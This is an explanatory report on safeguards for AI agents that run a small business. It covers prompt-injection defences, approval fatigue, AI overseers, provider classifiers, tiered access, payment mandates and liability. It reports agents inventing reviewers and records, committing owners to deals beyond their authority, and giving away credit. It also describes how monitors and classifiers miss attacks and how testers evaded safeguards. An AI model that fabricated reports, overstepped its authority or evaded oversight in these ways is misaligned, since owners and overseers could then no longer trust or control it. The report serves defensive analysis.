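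| Approved payees | Money can go only to known suppliers, or back to the card a customer used | Payments to strangers, such as the sender of a fake invoice |
| Approval threshold | The owner confirms any payment above $500 | A single large mistake |
| Delay | A payment to a new supplier waits 24 hours | Irreversible actions that somebody would have stopped |
| Independent log | The bank and the email provider keep records that the agent can't edit | Harm that continues because nobody has discovered it |

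Some of these limits need the owner's attention. She has to control the list of approved payees herself, and delaying payments helps only if somebody checks them before they go out. If something goes wrong, she has to cancel the agent's logins as well as stop the agent. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave another service with a working login, and it recommends logins that expire quickly.

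The log has to be independent because agents sometimes invent records. A vending agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, told one of Andon Labs' founders that at least two members of a pricing team reviewed every price change. When he asked for their names, it made up four people. An owner who asked such an agent whether her shop separated its duties would probably have been told that it did. An agent on the same model also summarized a safety inspection report that didn't exist.

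### How much a spending cap saves

If the bank enforces the $2,000 daily cap and the owner takes three days to notice a problem and stop the agent, the shop can lose at most $6,000 in direct payments. If the agent had free use of an account holding $100,000, it could lose the whole amount in an afternoon.

The most the owner can lose is the daily cap multiplied by the number of days before somebody stops the agent, up to the balance of the account. Faster detection therefore helps as much as a lower cap, and it lets the agent work as before. With a daily cap of $2,000, an owner who checks the bank statement every evening can lose $2,000, while one who checks once a month can lose about $60,000.

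A lower cap would block some legitimate payments. A cap of $1,000 a day would limit the exposure over three days to $3,000, but the agent couldn't pay the hotel's $1,400 refund. With a cap of $2,000 a day, it couldn't pay both that refund and the supplier's $840 bill on the same day.

A cap also does little to prevent slow losses. Andon Market's balance fell by about $40,000 between April and mid-September, or roughly $250 a day. A $2,000 cap would hardly have affected that, because the shop's problem was low sales.

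A spending cap also doesn't limit what an agent can promise. An agent committed Sebastian Heyneman to a sponsorship worth 24,000 Swiss francs without paying anything. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. The company has approved the supplier and the price is within the agent's limit, so the agent may renew the subscription. But it would then be signing a contract, which nobody assigned it to do.

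One of Andon Labs' vending agents sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs counts this as a loss of $49,000, although no money had left the account. The agent later cancelled orders from the same promotion. A real shop's customers might expect it to keep such a promise.

Three other kinds of harm fall outside the spending cap. An agent can leak customers' addresses without spending anything, and the leak can't be undone. It can lie to a supplier about a rival's quote, which saves the shop money. It can also ignore customers who are entitled to refunds, which means spending less than it should. Least privilege reduces the number of addresses an agent could leak, but to catch the lies and missing refunds, somebody has to read the agent's messages or listen to the people it deals with.

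### Designs against prompt injection

A spending cap limits what an attacker can take after a successful prompt injection. Other designs try to stop the attacker's text from controlling the agent at all. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six of them. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

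In the simplest design, a customer-service agent can only choose from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order, and never reads the results. In another, a separate model checks each incoming file and can output only whether it is an invoice, so the most a malicious file can do is be wrongly counted as one. These designs work by preventing agents from doing arbitrary tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees as long as they depend on the current kind of language model.

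#### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, allows more varied work. It separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted material. If the lamp shop's owner asked it to pay the supplier's latest invoice, it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model sees only her request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, takes the amount from it and pays the supplier.
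2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, explains.
4. Before the payment, the software checks those labels against the owner's rules. She might accept an amount from an invoice but require the account number to come from her list of approved payees.

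An instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the invoice. The instruction could still lead the second model to return the wrong amount, so the shop needs its payment limits as well.

The labels matter because simple permissions don't distinguish between the kinds of data an agent sends. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a company lets an agent send email, sensitive data can leak in a plausible-looking email. Software that tracks where each value came from can allow a reply about the hotel's own order and block one that contains another customer's records.

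#### Measured results

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 percent succeeded when every agent used it. The researchers set no rules about data, so this improvement came only from separating planning from reading.

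The remaining attacks all succeeded where one agent handed work to another. Text from an outside source was included in one agent's request, and the next agent trusted the whole request. Peters-Gill and colleagues then gave the agents a separate channel for data that the receiving planner couldn't read, and no attack succeeded. The fixed-format refund request between the lamp shop's agents uses much the same idea.

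This protection made the agents less useful. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The extra channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write its program before it sees any data, so it needs to know what form the data will take. That is hard to know for a shop's mail, which includes many things nobody planned for.

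Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences against attacks that adapt to the defence. On one model, a filter that had stopped every standard attack let through 28 percent of the adaptive ones. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of the five models.

The researchers also found that attacks succeeded more often when users left more decisions to the agent. With no defence, attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, succeeded 43.3 percent of the time when the user had specified everything, and 87.5 percent of the time when the user left the choice of action to a document, such as a to-do list. An instruction to run a shop at a profit leaves the agent to choose nearly every action.

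Some of the stricter designs performed well even on these open tasks, partly because they often let the agent read but not change anything. This restriction makes the agent safe but also prevents it from running a shop. Progent, a system that restricts which tools an agent may use and how, reduced usefulness by at most 7 points in the main tests. But on a second, more open-ended set of tasks, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 46.7 percent without a defence and only 6.7 percent with Progent.

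*INFUSE* (2026) reports a less favourable result for agents that run computer commands. Neither Progent nor a control modelled on CaMeL clearly improved security, and Progent cut usefulness by 64 to 75 percent on three of four models. *INFUSE* applies this conclusion only to its own adaptations, which kept CaMeL's central idea but not the full system. A company that copies only that idea may therefore get less protection than the published figures suggest.

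The newest models resist many attacks without any of these designs. GPT-5.5 blocked all 949 attacks in the CaMeL study by itself, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might have succeeded. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in an outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against its latest models without additional safeguards. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 500 of them would have about a 36 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An agent that can spend money therefore probably needs safeguards beyond the model's own resistance to attacks.

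#### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in any one session: it reads untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. A task that needs all three requires a person's approval or some other reliable check.

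| Agent in the lamp shop | Reads untrusted text | Sees private data | Acts outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies to customers | Yes | Yes | No, a person sends them |
| Looks for new suppliers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pays bills | No, only records a person has checked | Yes | Yes |
| Runs the whole shop | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent that runs the whole shop fails the test. An agent that only handles complaints like the hotel's also fails, unless the owner splits that job or approves the refund herself.

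The rule is easy to apply, but it covers only one danger. Meta says it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The agent that looks for new suppliers satisfies the rule but could still invent a rival quote.

### Human approval

Several of these limits require a person to approve or reject an action. The lamp shop's agent takes about 200 steps a day. Spending 30 seconds on each would take the owner 100 minutes a day, a good part of the time the agent was meant to save. If she had to approve only payments above $500, new suppliers and contracts, she might face two or three decisions a day.

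Human approval prevented some losses in Andon Labs' trials. Somebody impersonated an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but a person had to complete every purchase, and nobody placed the order. Another agent tried to license language-processing algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a customer who claimed to have $1 million, but a human reviewer stopped the email. Both requests were absurd for a vending machine business, so they were fairly easy to catch.

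Reviewers do much worse when dangerous requests are rare. The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which traditionally asked its user before running many commands. Anthropic found that users approved 97 percent of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. At 30 seconds a request, the lamp shop's owner would reach her fiftieth in 25 minutes.

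Anthropic was studying its own product, and it used the results to justify replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so an owner protecting her own bank account might well pay more attention. But the low stakes don't explain the difference between early and late requests as easily, since the testers had equally little to lose throughout.

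People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Anthropic's users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Many of those plans may have been rejected for reasons unrelated to safety, but the users were at least reading them. The lamp shop's owner would probably do better to approve a weekly purchasing plan than to approve each order.

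Too many permission requests can also lead people to turn off some or all of them. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had at some point either switched off Claude Code's permission requests or told it to stop asking about a type of command.

### A second AI as the check

Auto mode, Anthropic's replacement for these requests, uses a second AI system to approve or block each action. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 943.

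Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they might persuade the checker to make a bad decision. The checker also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, so instructions hidden in them can't reach it directly.

In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the checker missed 17 percent. It also blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions by mistake. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. In the lamp shop, for example, the owner who wrote "sort out the hotel" might or might not have been consenting to a $1,400 refund. Anthropic says the system shouldn't replace careful human review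 where the stakes are high.

A second AI is a weaker check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an agent gets one payment in 100 wrong and a checker misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one payment in 1,000 will go through with an error. But if the checker shares the misunderstanding behind half of the agent's errors, it will miss all of those and a tenth of the rest, or 55 percent in total, and about one payment in 180 will go through with an error. Anthropic saw something like this in Project Vend, where the AI chief executive had many of the shopkeeper's blind spots.

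A model from another company would probably share fewer mistakes, although it may have learned from much of the same text. Different information may help more, since even a simple program with a fresh count of the shelf would have caught the lamp shop's stock error.

#### Andon Labs' overseers

Andon Labs used AI overseers for its seven vending machines in 2025. The overseers ran alongside the shop agents, looked for clear misconduct and reported it immediately. To save money, Andon Labs showed each overseer only a short stretch of messages at a time. The stretches overlapped so that two related messages wouldn't end up in separate checks.

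The overseers often couldn't tell whether an agent was telling the truth. If an agent tells a customer that her refund went out on Monday, an overseer that can see only Wednesday's messages can't check. So Andon Labs also exported the full history from time to time and gave it to a reasoning model in much larger pieces. This second review could find longer deceptions, but only after they had happened. In the exposure sum, it reduces the number of days before detection but not the daily loss.

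Andon Labs also asked the agents every day to reflect on their goals, and it read notes that it had told them were private. Its staff read almost every conversation with customers, which was possible with seven machines but wouldn't be with 7,000. The safety report gives examples of misconduct but not the rate at which the overseers caught it, so it is hard to say how much the overseers added to what the staff found by reading.

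### What the limits take away

Each of these limits removes some of the autonomy that let the agent run the whole business. Under the $500 threshold, a person has to approve both the $840 order for more lamps and the $1,400 refund, so the hotel has to wait if the owner is asleep. A 24-hour delay on a new supplier could lose a sale to a faster shop. An agent that plans before it reads can't change its plan in response to something unexpected in an email.

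Slow approval can also cause problems. People handled refunds for Andon Labs' vending agents, and they once didn't respond for at least half an hour while customers were asking for their money. The AI agent acting as chief executive declared a payment "apocalypse" and filled its records with useless notes and tasks.

Petersson is therefore partly right that people become the bottleneck. The owner who makes three decisions a day still leaves the agent nearly all of its 200 steps, so she keeps most of the saving in labour, but the shop can't run without her. Andon Labs, which advertises organisations with no humans in the loop, made the same compromise in its safety report. It planned to keep a person in charge of high-stakes actions until it was certain that its models and controls could withstand manipulation.

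The owner can relax the limits as evidence accumulates, which is roughly what OpenAI recommends. Suppose she checks 300 payments under $500 and finds no mistakes. If future payments are similar, she can be 95 percent confident that the agent gets fewer than about one in 100 of them wrong, and she might stop checking the small ones. These checks are much weaker evidence about a $5,000 payment, because the agent has never made one.

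## Restrictions set by the model's provider

Spending caps and approval rules don't help if the lamp shop's owner is the swindler, because she sets them. But unless she runs the model on her own computers, every step her agent takes passes through the model's provider, which can refuse the work, look for signs of fraud, ask who she is or close her account.

### Refusals and classifiers

A provider's usage policy prohibits customers from using its models for certain purposes, such as writing malicious software or secretly monitoring people. The policy doesn't prevent misuse by itself, but it gives the provider grounds to act. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists repeated violations among the reasons for banning an account.

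Developers also train their models to refuse requests that break the policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model gave a harmless response to 94.67 percent of harmful requests when it had no other instructions, and to 99.53 percent in Anthropic's own app, where it also gets safety instructions. It refused 0.34 percent of harmless requests in the app and none when it had no other instructions.

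A shop's owner usually writes its agent's instructions, so the lower figure better indicates what a dishonest owner would face. Even that figure may be too optimistic, because Anthropic found that the model was more likely than recent Claude models to follow instructions to lie if it judged the harm to be small.

The model also refused less often when it had tools. It refused 90.3 percent of malicious programming requests and 85.71 percent of 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer. Anthropic ran these tests without the other safeguards it uses in its products.

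The most important of those safeguards is the classifier, a separate program that checks conversations and can block them. Fable 5.1 has a two-stage classifier for hacking. A small program called a probe examines the model's internal calculations in every conversation and passes any that seem related to hacking to a second language model, which checks them. In most products, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 already handed over certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry in this way.

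Classifiers now need less computing power and make fewer mistakes. The first version of Anthropic's method, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and required 23.7 percent more computing power. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported a system that flagged only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and used about a fortieth of the computing power of one of their earlier designs. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons, and none found a method that worked on all eight. Experts outside the paid testing programme did find such a method for an earlier version.

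These results cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few businesses need to discuss in detail. Hacking is harder to separate from legitimate work, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers still block some harmless requests. In one set of tests with hidden attacks on agents, about half of the model's programming runs switched to the older model. An ordinary business would probably see fewer switches because it faces fewer attacks.

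A blocked step can disrupt an agent's work more than a person's use of a chatbot. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that its safety checks may stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work that doesn't appear related to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a person may be able to review a paused action and continue. When a company's own software calls the model, the task stops, so the hotel might wait for its refund until somebody notices.

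### Why business fraud is hard to screen

A provider that wanted to detect fraud in the lamp shop would have to judge tasks like these.

| Task | Honest reason | Dishonest reason | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologise to 50 customers for late lamps | The supplier is late | The shop never ordered any lamps | Orders to suppliers |
| Enter 200 past sales in the ledger | The owner fell behind | She wants a loan based on false accounts | Payments into the shop's bank account |
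| Ask a foreign dealer for a quote | The dealer is cheaper | The goods are for a buyer under sanctions | Who finally receives the goods |
| Answer customers as "Anna" | Anna works there | Anna doesn't exist | Staff records |

The request can be worded identically in both cases, which made the dating apps and the Moscow procurement office in Anthropic's threat reports hard to detect.

An agent that runs a whole shop may be easier to screen for fraud than a collection of separate tools, because one provider can see that the shop is sending apologies to customers but no orders to suppliers. But a swindler can hide this by using another company's model for part of the work, or by having the agent write fake supplier orders. The provider also can't check whether a parcel contains a lamp, so a bank or a customer may have better evidence.

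### The base-rate problem

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider handles 1 million tasks a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95 percent of the malicious tasks and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others. It therefore flags 95 malicious tasks and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its flags are correct.

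If a reviewer needed ten minutes to check each flag, the provider would need more than 100 people working eight-hour days to find those 95 tasks. Blocking every flagged task automatically would interrupt about 50 legitimate tasks for each malicious one.

Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching the last few malicious tasks. A classifier that caught all 100 would add only five correct flags. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05 percent would leave about 600 flags a day, 16 percent of them correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless task in 10,500. Cunningham and colleagues achieved a flag rate of 0.05 percent for weapons, but a fraud classifier would probably do worse because it would have to recognise deceptions such as a false apology.

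### Monitoring whole accounts

A provider can make better use of the same classifier by counting the flags on each account. Suppose the million tasks come from 5,000 shops that each submit 200 tasks a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, an honest shop has about a 63 percent chance of at least one flag on any given day. A provider that closed accounts at the first flag would close most honest shops' accounts within a day.

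An honest shop would get about seven flags a week. Even if the classifier were poor at recognising fraud and flagged only 2 percent of a fraudulent shop's tasks, that shop would get about 28. If the provider investigated every account with 20 or more flags in a week, it would find about 95 percent of such fraudulent shops in their first week and would wrongly investigate roughly one honest shop a month.

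However, this calculation assumes that false alarms fall on honest shops at random. A shop that sells lock-picking tools might trigger the classifier every day, and the provider would investigate it repeatedly. Letting a reviewer mark the shop as legitimate would solve this, but a swindler might then want to buy the shop's account.

To prevent hacking, OpenAI already has its model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, and it bases its monitoring on more of those users' activity. Extending this to fraud would require the provider to know what normal activity looks like in many kinds of business.

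### Identity checks on customers

The swindler could avoid attention by splitting her work among 20 accounts, each of which would get only one or two flags a week. Identity checks make this harder. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organisation. A business may have to provide its legal name and a tax or registration number, and explain how it intends to use OpenAI's products. But OpenAI requires verification only for certain products, models and programmes.

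Anthropic asks for a physical identity document, and sometimes a live selfie, in what it calls "a few use cases". SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that, under a change that took effect in July, users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned can confirm their identity as part of an appeal.

An identity check shows who a customer is but not what she plans to do, so a swindler with a registered company and a valid passport would pass. The check would still make it harder for her to return after a ban, and it would give the police a name. It would be less effective against criminals who steal a verified customer's login or pay somebody else to open an account.

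### Access for approved users

Some providers reserve their most dangerous capabilities for customers they have vetted. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in certain fields, is available only to approved users. At launch, Anthropic offered looser biology safeguards through a verification programme and planned to do the same for cybersecurity "in the near future". eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Mythos was limited to certain US organisations.

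OpenAI has reached a similar arrangement in stages. It began a pilot in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). By August, its Daybreak programme for security work had two tiers, and the higher one gave partners a more advanced model (Moon, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, 2026).

OpenAI then concluded that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop attacks on them without a person guiding each step. It trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with hacking. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it next to Daybreak Blue, the tier for defenders. The testers include the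 US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name those companies, according to Fortune (2026).

In November, OpenAI offered a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of customers in another tier, Daybreak Red. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that these customers face additional identity requirements and closer monitoring.

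### Whether tiers would work for business skills

Tiered access suits fields where few people need the dangerous skill and a provider can identify most of those who do. Providers can also restrict cybersecurity work fairly precisely. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in a program's source code, which defenders usually have, but not in the compiled program, which is often all an attacker has. This rule inconveniences some honest researchers, but far fewer than a full ban on looking for flaws would.

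Bookkeeping, negotiation and customer service are different because nearly every business needs them. If a provider reserved them for approved users, it would have to vet millions of ordinary businesses, and most fraudsters would presumably claim to run one.

A provider could instead set tiers by scale, for example by letting an unverified business contact 100 new people a day and a verified one contact thousands. The limit would hardly affect the lamp shop. A fake shop that made $2.50 from each person it contacted would earn at most $250 a day, so it would need 100 days to make the $25,000 it could otherwise make from one large mailing, and by then its customers would probably have complained to their banks.

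The studio that ran thousands of invented dating profiles would have hit a limit on new contacts almost immediately. But that limit would do little to stop an owner from using an agent to falsify one set of financial accounts for one large loan. A provider would also have to stop people from opening many small accounts to get around the limit, which again requires identity checks.

### Open models

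None of these measures restrict someone who downloads an open model and runs it herself. The developer can't see what she does with it or close an account, and she can train the model to stop refusing. Only protections built into the model, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, have much chance of lasting.

According to The Vanguard USA, security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with their safeguards removed. The disadvantage depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Open models lag far behind the best models at running a shop. The open model Kimi K3 made less than half as much as the winner in both the July vending competition and AutoVend. But Claude Sonnet 5.5, a closed model, also made less than half as much as the winner in AutoVend, so the gap between open models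 and ordinary closed models may be small.

A gap in earnings doesn't correspond to an exact number of months, and it matters less for simple crimes. A swindler who needs to apologise to customers for late lamps can use a fairly weak model, while someone trying to break into a well-protected network gains more from the best one. Provider restrictions therefore probably do more to prevent difficult attacks than ordinary fraud. They may still hinder swindlers somewhat, since the criminals in the threat reports used Claude and ChatGPT even though open models were available.

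Offenders can also combine the two kinds of model. Anthropic reports that when outside testers tried to get around Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, only four sessions produced a working attack, all with help from a less capable model. A provider that monitors its own model closely may see only the harmless part of such a project.

### Confidential records

To screen effectively, a provider has to look across an account, but a business agent's account contains nearly all of the business's information. The lamp shop's account would include customers' addresses, supplier prices and the clerk's wages. A rival would like to see the supplier prices, and a thief who broke into the provider's systems could steal the records of thousands of shops at once.

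The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, an opinion piece from a libertarian think tank, opposes broad rules that would require AI companies to check and monitor their customers. In its hypothetical example, a company must tell its provider how many accounts it wants, what share will be used for cyber work and what that work involves, and the provider keeps logs for at least 30 days. The piece argues that regulators couldn't reliably separate risky work from routine work and would probably monitor too much. It recommends first trying heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger security, but accepts that identity checks may make sense for early access to the most advanced systems in critical areas.

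The base-rate calculation supports the worry about routine work, because nearly all the tasks that reviewers opened would belong to honest customers. But a provider can limit what reviewers see by having software count the flags and show them only the accounts that passed the threshold, starting with a summary without names. This would keep most shops' records from the provider's staff, though its computers would still process them.

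### Power over who may trade

A shop that relies on one agent for its orders, customer service and bookkeeping can't easily operate if the agent's provider closes its account. The provider would therefore have a power over the shop somewhat like a bank's, but less experience of using it. In the account-monitoring example, roughly one honest shop a month would be investigated, and a reviewer who hastily closed its account could put it out of business.

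Appeals are still limited. OpenAI tells customers that nobody can manually override a verification result and that it won't give further details about a decision. Customers who fail verification can keep the access they already have, and some may be able to retry or appeal. Anthropic has an appeal form for people who believe it banned them wrongly. Neither arrangement would be much help to a shop with 40 lamps to deliver that week.

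Restricted access can also favour some businesses over others. A security company outside the United States that can't get Mythos 5.1 may lose customers to an American one that can, even if both are equally trustworthy. The provider may have good safety reasons to start with organisations it can vet easily, but it also chooses which businesses get an advantage.

A provider could reduce the harm from its mistakes by explaining each closure, having a person review it and letting the owner export her records. It could also block new payments and mass mailings while letting the agent answer existing customers and process refunds. An honest shop could then keep most of its customers during an appeal. A fraudulent one would have more time to hide its money, so the provider would have to restrict payments quickly and leave the rest of the account open for longer.

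## Identity and legal liability of businesses run by agents

Closing a fraudulent shop's account doesn't return the money it has already taken. Suppose a customer pays the fake lamp shop $50 and no lamp arrives. He has dealt only with an agent that signs its emails "Anna". To get his money back, he has to find out who runs the shop and whether the law holds that person responsible. The agent's provider may have checked the owner's identity, but it has no general duty to tell the customer who the owner is.

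### Agent identifiers

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed that each running copy of an AI system should have its own identifier, as each Boeing 747 does. The model's name wouldn't help the customer tell the fake shop from an honest one, because both may use the same model.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) add identity binding and certification. Identity binding means checking who a person or company is and linking them to the agent. Certification attaches claims to the agent that others can check, such as which tools it can use or how often a person reviews its work. For a company run by agents, they suggest that at least one human should be able to answer for each agent's actions.

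A trusted intermediary could hold that person's name and release it for legal action, much as a vehicle registry does with the names of car owners, so the customer wouldn't necessarily see it. This would protect honest owners from harassment, but somebody would have to decide who may ask for a name and on what grounds, which Chan and colleagues leave open.

An identifier could also connect complaints from different websites. If the swindler's agent creates several helpers and each cheats customers on a different site, a shared identifier would show that the helpers are linked. Ordinary login records can't do this because each covers only one service.

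However, thieves can steal identifiers, and swindlers can go without them unless banks and websites refuse to deal with unidentified agents. Certificates can also mislead people. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study which found that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one. A certificate that is easy to get can attract dishonest businesses, which may have more to gain from it than honest ones.

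### Showing who authorised what

A name doesn't show what the owner allowed her agent to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three digital records that other companies can verify. One identifies the owner and another the agent. The owner signs the third, which links the other two and can state what the agent may do and when its permission ends. The scheme extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that let people log in to one service with an account from another.

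Such a record might have helped Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship he couldn't afford. The Swiss businessman's software could have checked the record and found that the agent wasn't authorized to commit Heyneman to that amount.

South and colleagues recommend basing an agent's limits on specific resources that ordinary software can control, such as one bank account or one folder. A model could translate an instruction such as "don't share sensitive data" into precise rules for the owner to approve, though the owner might miss a mistake.

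Agents may also hand work to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes credentials that can't gain permissions as they pass from one agent to the next. With these credentials, an agent allowed to spend $1,000 couldn't authorise a helper to spend $5,000. It could still give the helper the full $1,000 for a $100 job, because a model may decide how much authority to pass on.

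These records could change who bears a loss. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an owner can be bound by a deal she never authorized if a reasonable outsider would think her representative was allowed to make it. A customer who accepts a 40 percent discount from the lamp shop's agent might rely on this doctrine. But if his software could have read in the records that discounts stop at 10 percent, he would probably find it harder to argue that his belief was reasonable.

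### One purchase with the owner away

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google started, uses signed permissions called mandates. Suppose the lamp shop's owner wants her agent to buy 28 lamps while she is away. Adapted from AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One covers what it may buy (up to 28 lamps, at no more than $30 each, from her usual supplier) and the other covers how it may pay.
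2. A screen controlled by ordinary software shows her these limits. She confirms them with her fingerprint, and the software signs the mandates. They name the agent's digital key, so another agent can't use them.
3. She leaves. The agent assembles the order, and the supplier signs a statement of its contents and price, $840.
4. The agent fills in and signs closed mandates for this exact order.
5. The company that holds her payment details checks the payment against her limits and issues a token that the supplier can use to collect the money.
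6. The supplier checks that the order matches its own statement and her limits. Its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that order.
7. The supplier and the processor return signed receipts.

If the supplier raises the price to $31, the order breaks her limit. The supplier can reject it and ask for her approval.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what she allowed, what the agent bought and what the supplier agreed to sell. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* doesn't cover how to resolve the dispute. The records also can't show that the lamps arrived or that the shop needed them. An agent with a wrong stock count could make a useless purchase that passes every check.

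The protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker, but it relies partly on the agent not to use the same permission for several orders. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes work by Lan and colleagues that would make each permission usable only once, even if several requests arrived together. Without such a reliable check, the shop could place its order for 28 lamps twice.

### Payment protocols in late 2026

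The payment industry has several such schemes but hasn't settled on common rules. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops login standards, announced that it would draw on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent to write specifications for purchases by agents. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 sets out how a user gives permission, while Verifiable Intent turns that permission into evidence that a bank or merchant can check independently.

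Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, introduced in June, is closer to what a business run by an agent would need. It lets a business set spending limits for its agents and lets merchants see which business an agent is acting for, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*. Biometric Update's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* reports that the three companies are also working on shared rules for linking each agent to a verified operator.

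Much of this is still being tested. Visa extended its test programme to merchants and their payment companies on 18 November, with more than 140 participants. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, published a draft framework for ongoing permissions, such as a monthly budget, and took comments until 30 September. The draft does not cover methods for identifying agents, which EMVCo may address in later publications.

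Most of these schemes help a seller check a buyer's agent, but the agent that cheated the customer of the fake lamp shop was selling. A signed order would help him prove what the shop had promised, but he would still need somebody to claim against.

Even good records may not settle whether a consumer agreed to a purchase. Wagner and Mushahwar's *Who Said 'Buy'?* gives the example of a consumer who asks an agent for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair he would never have chosen. If he had set only a price limit, the records would show that the agent stayed within it, but he might reasonably feel that he had never agreed to buy those shoes.

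### Who is liable today

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused him a refund.

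Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

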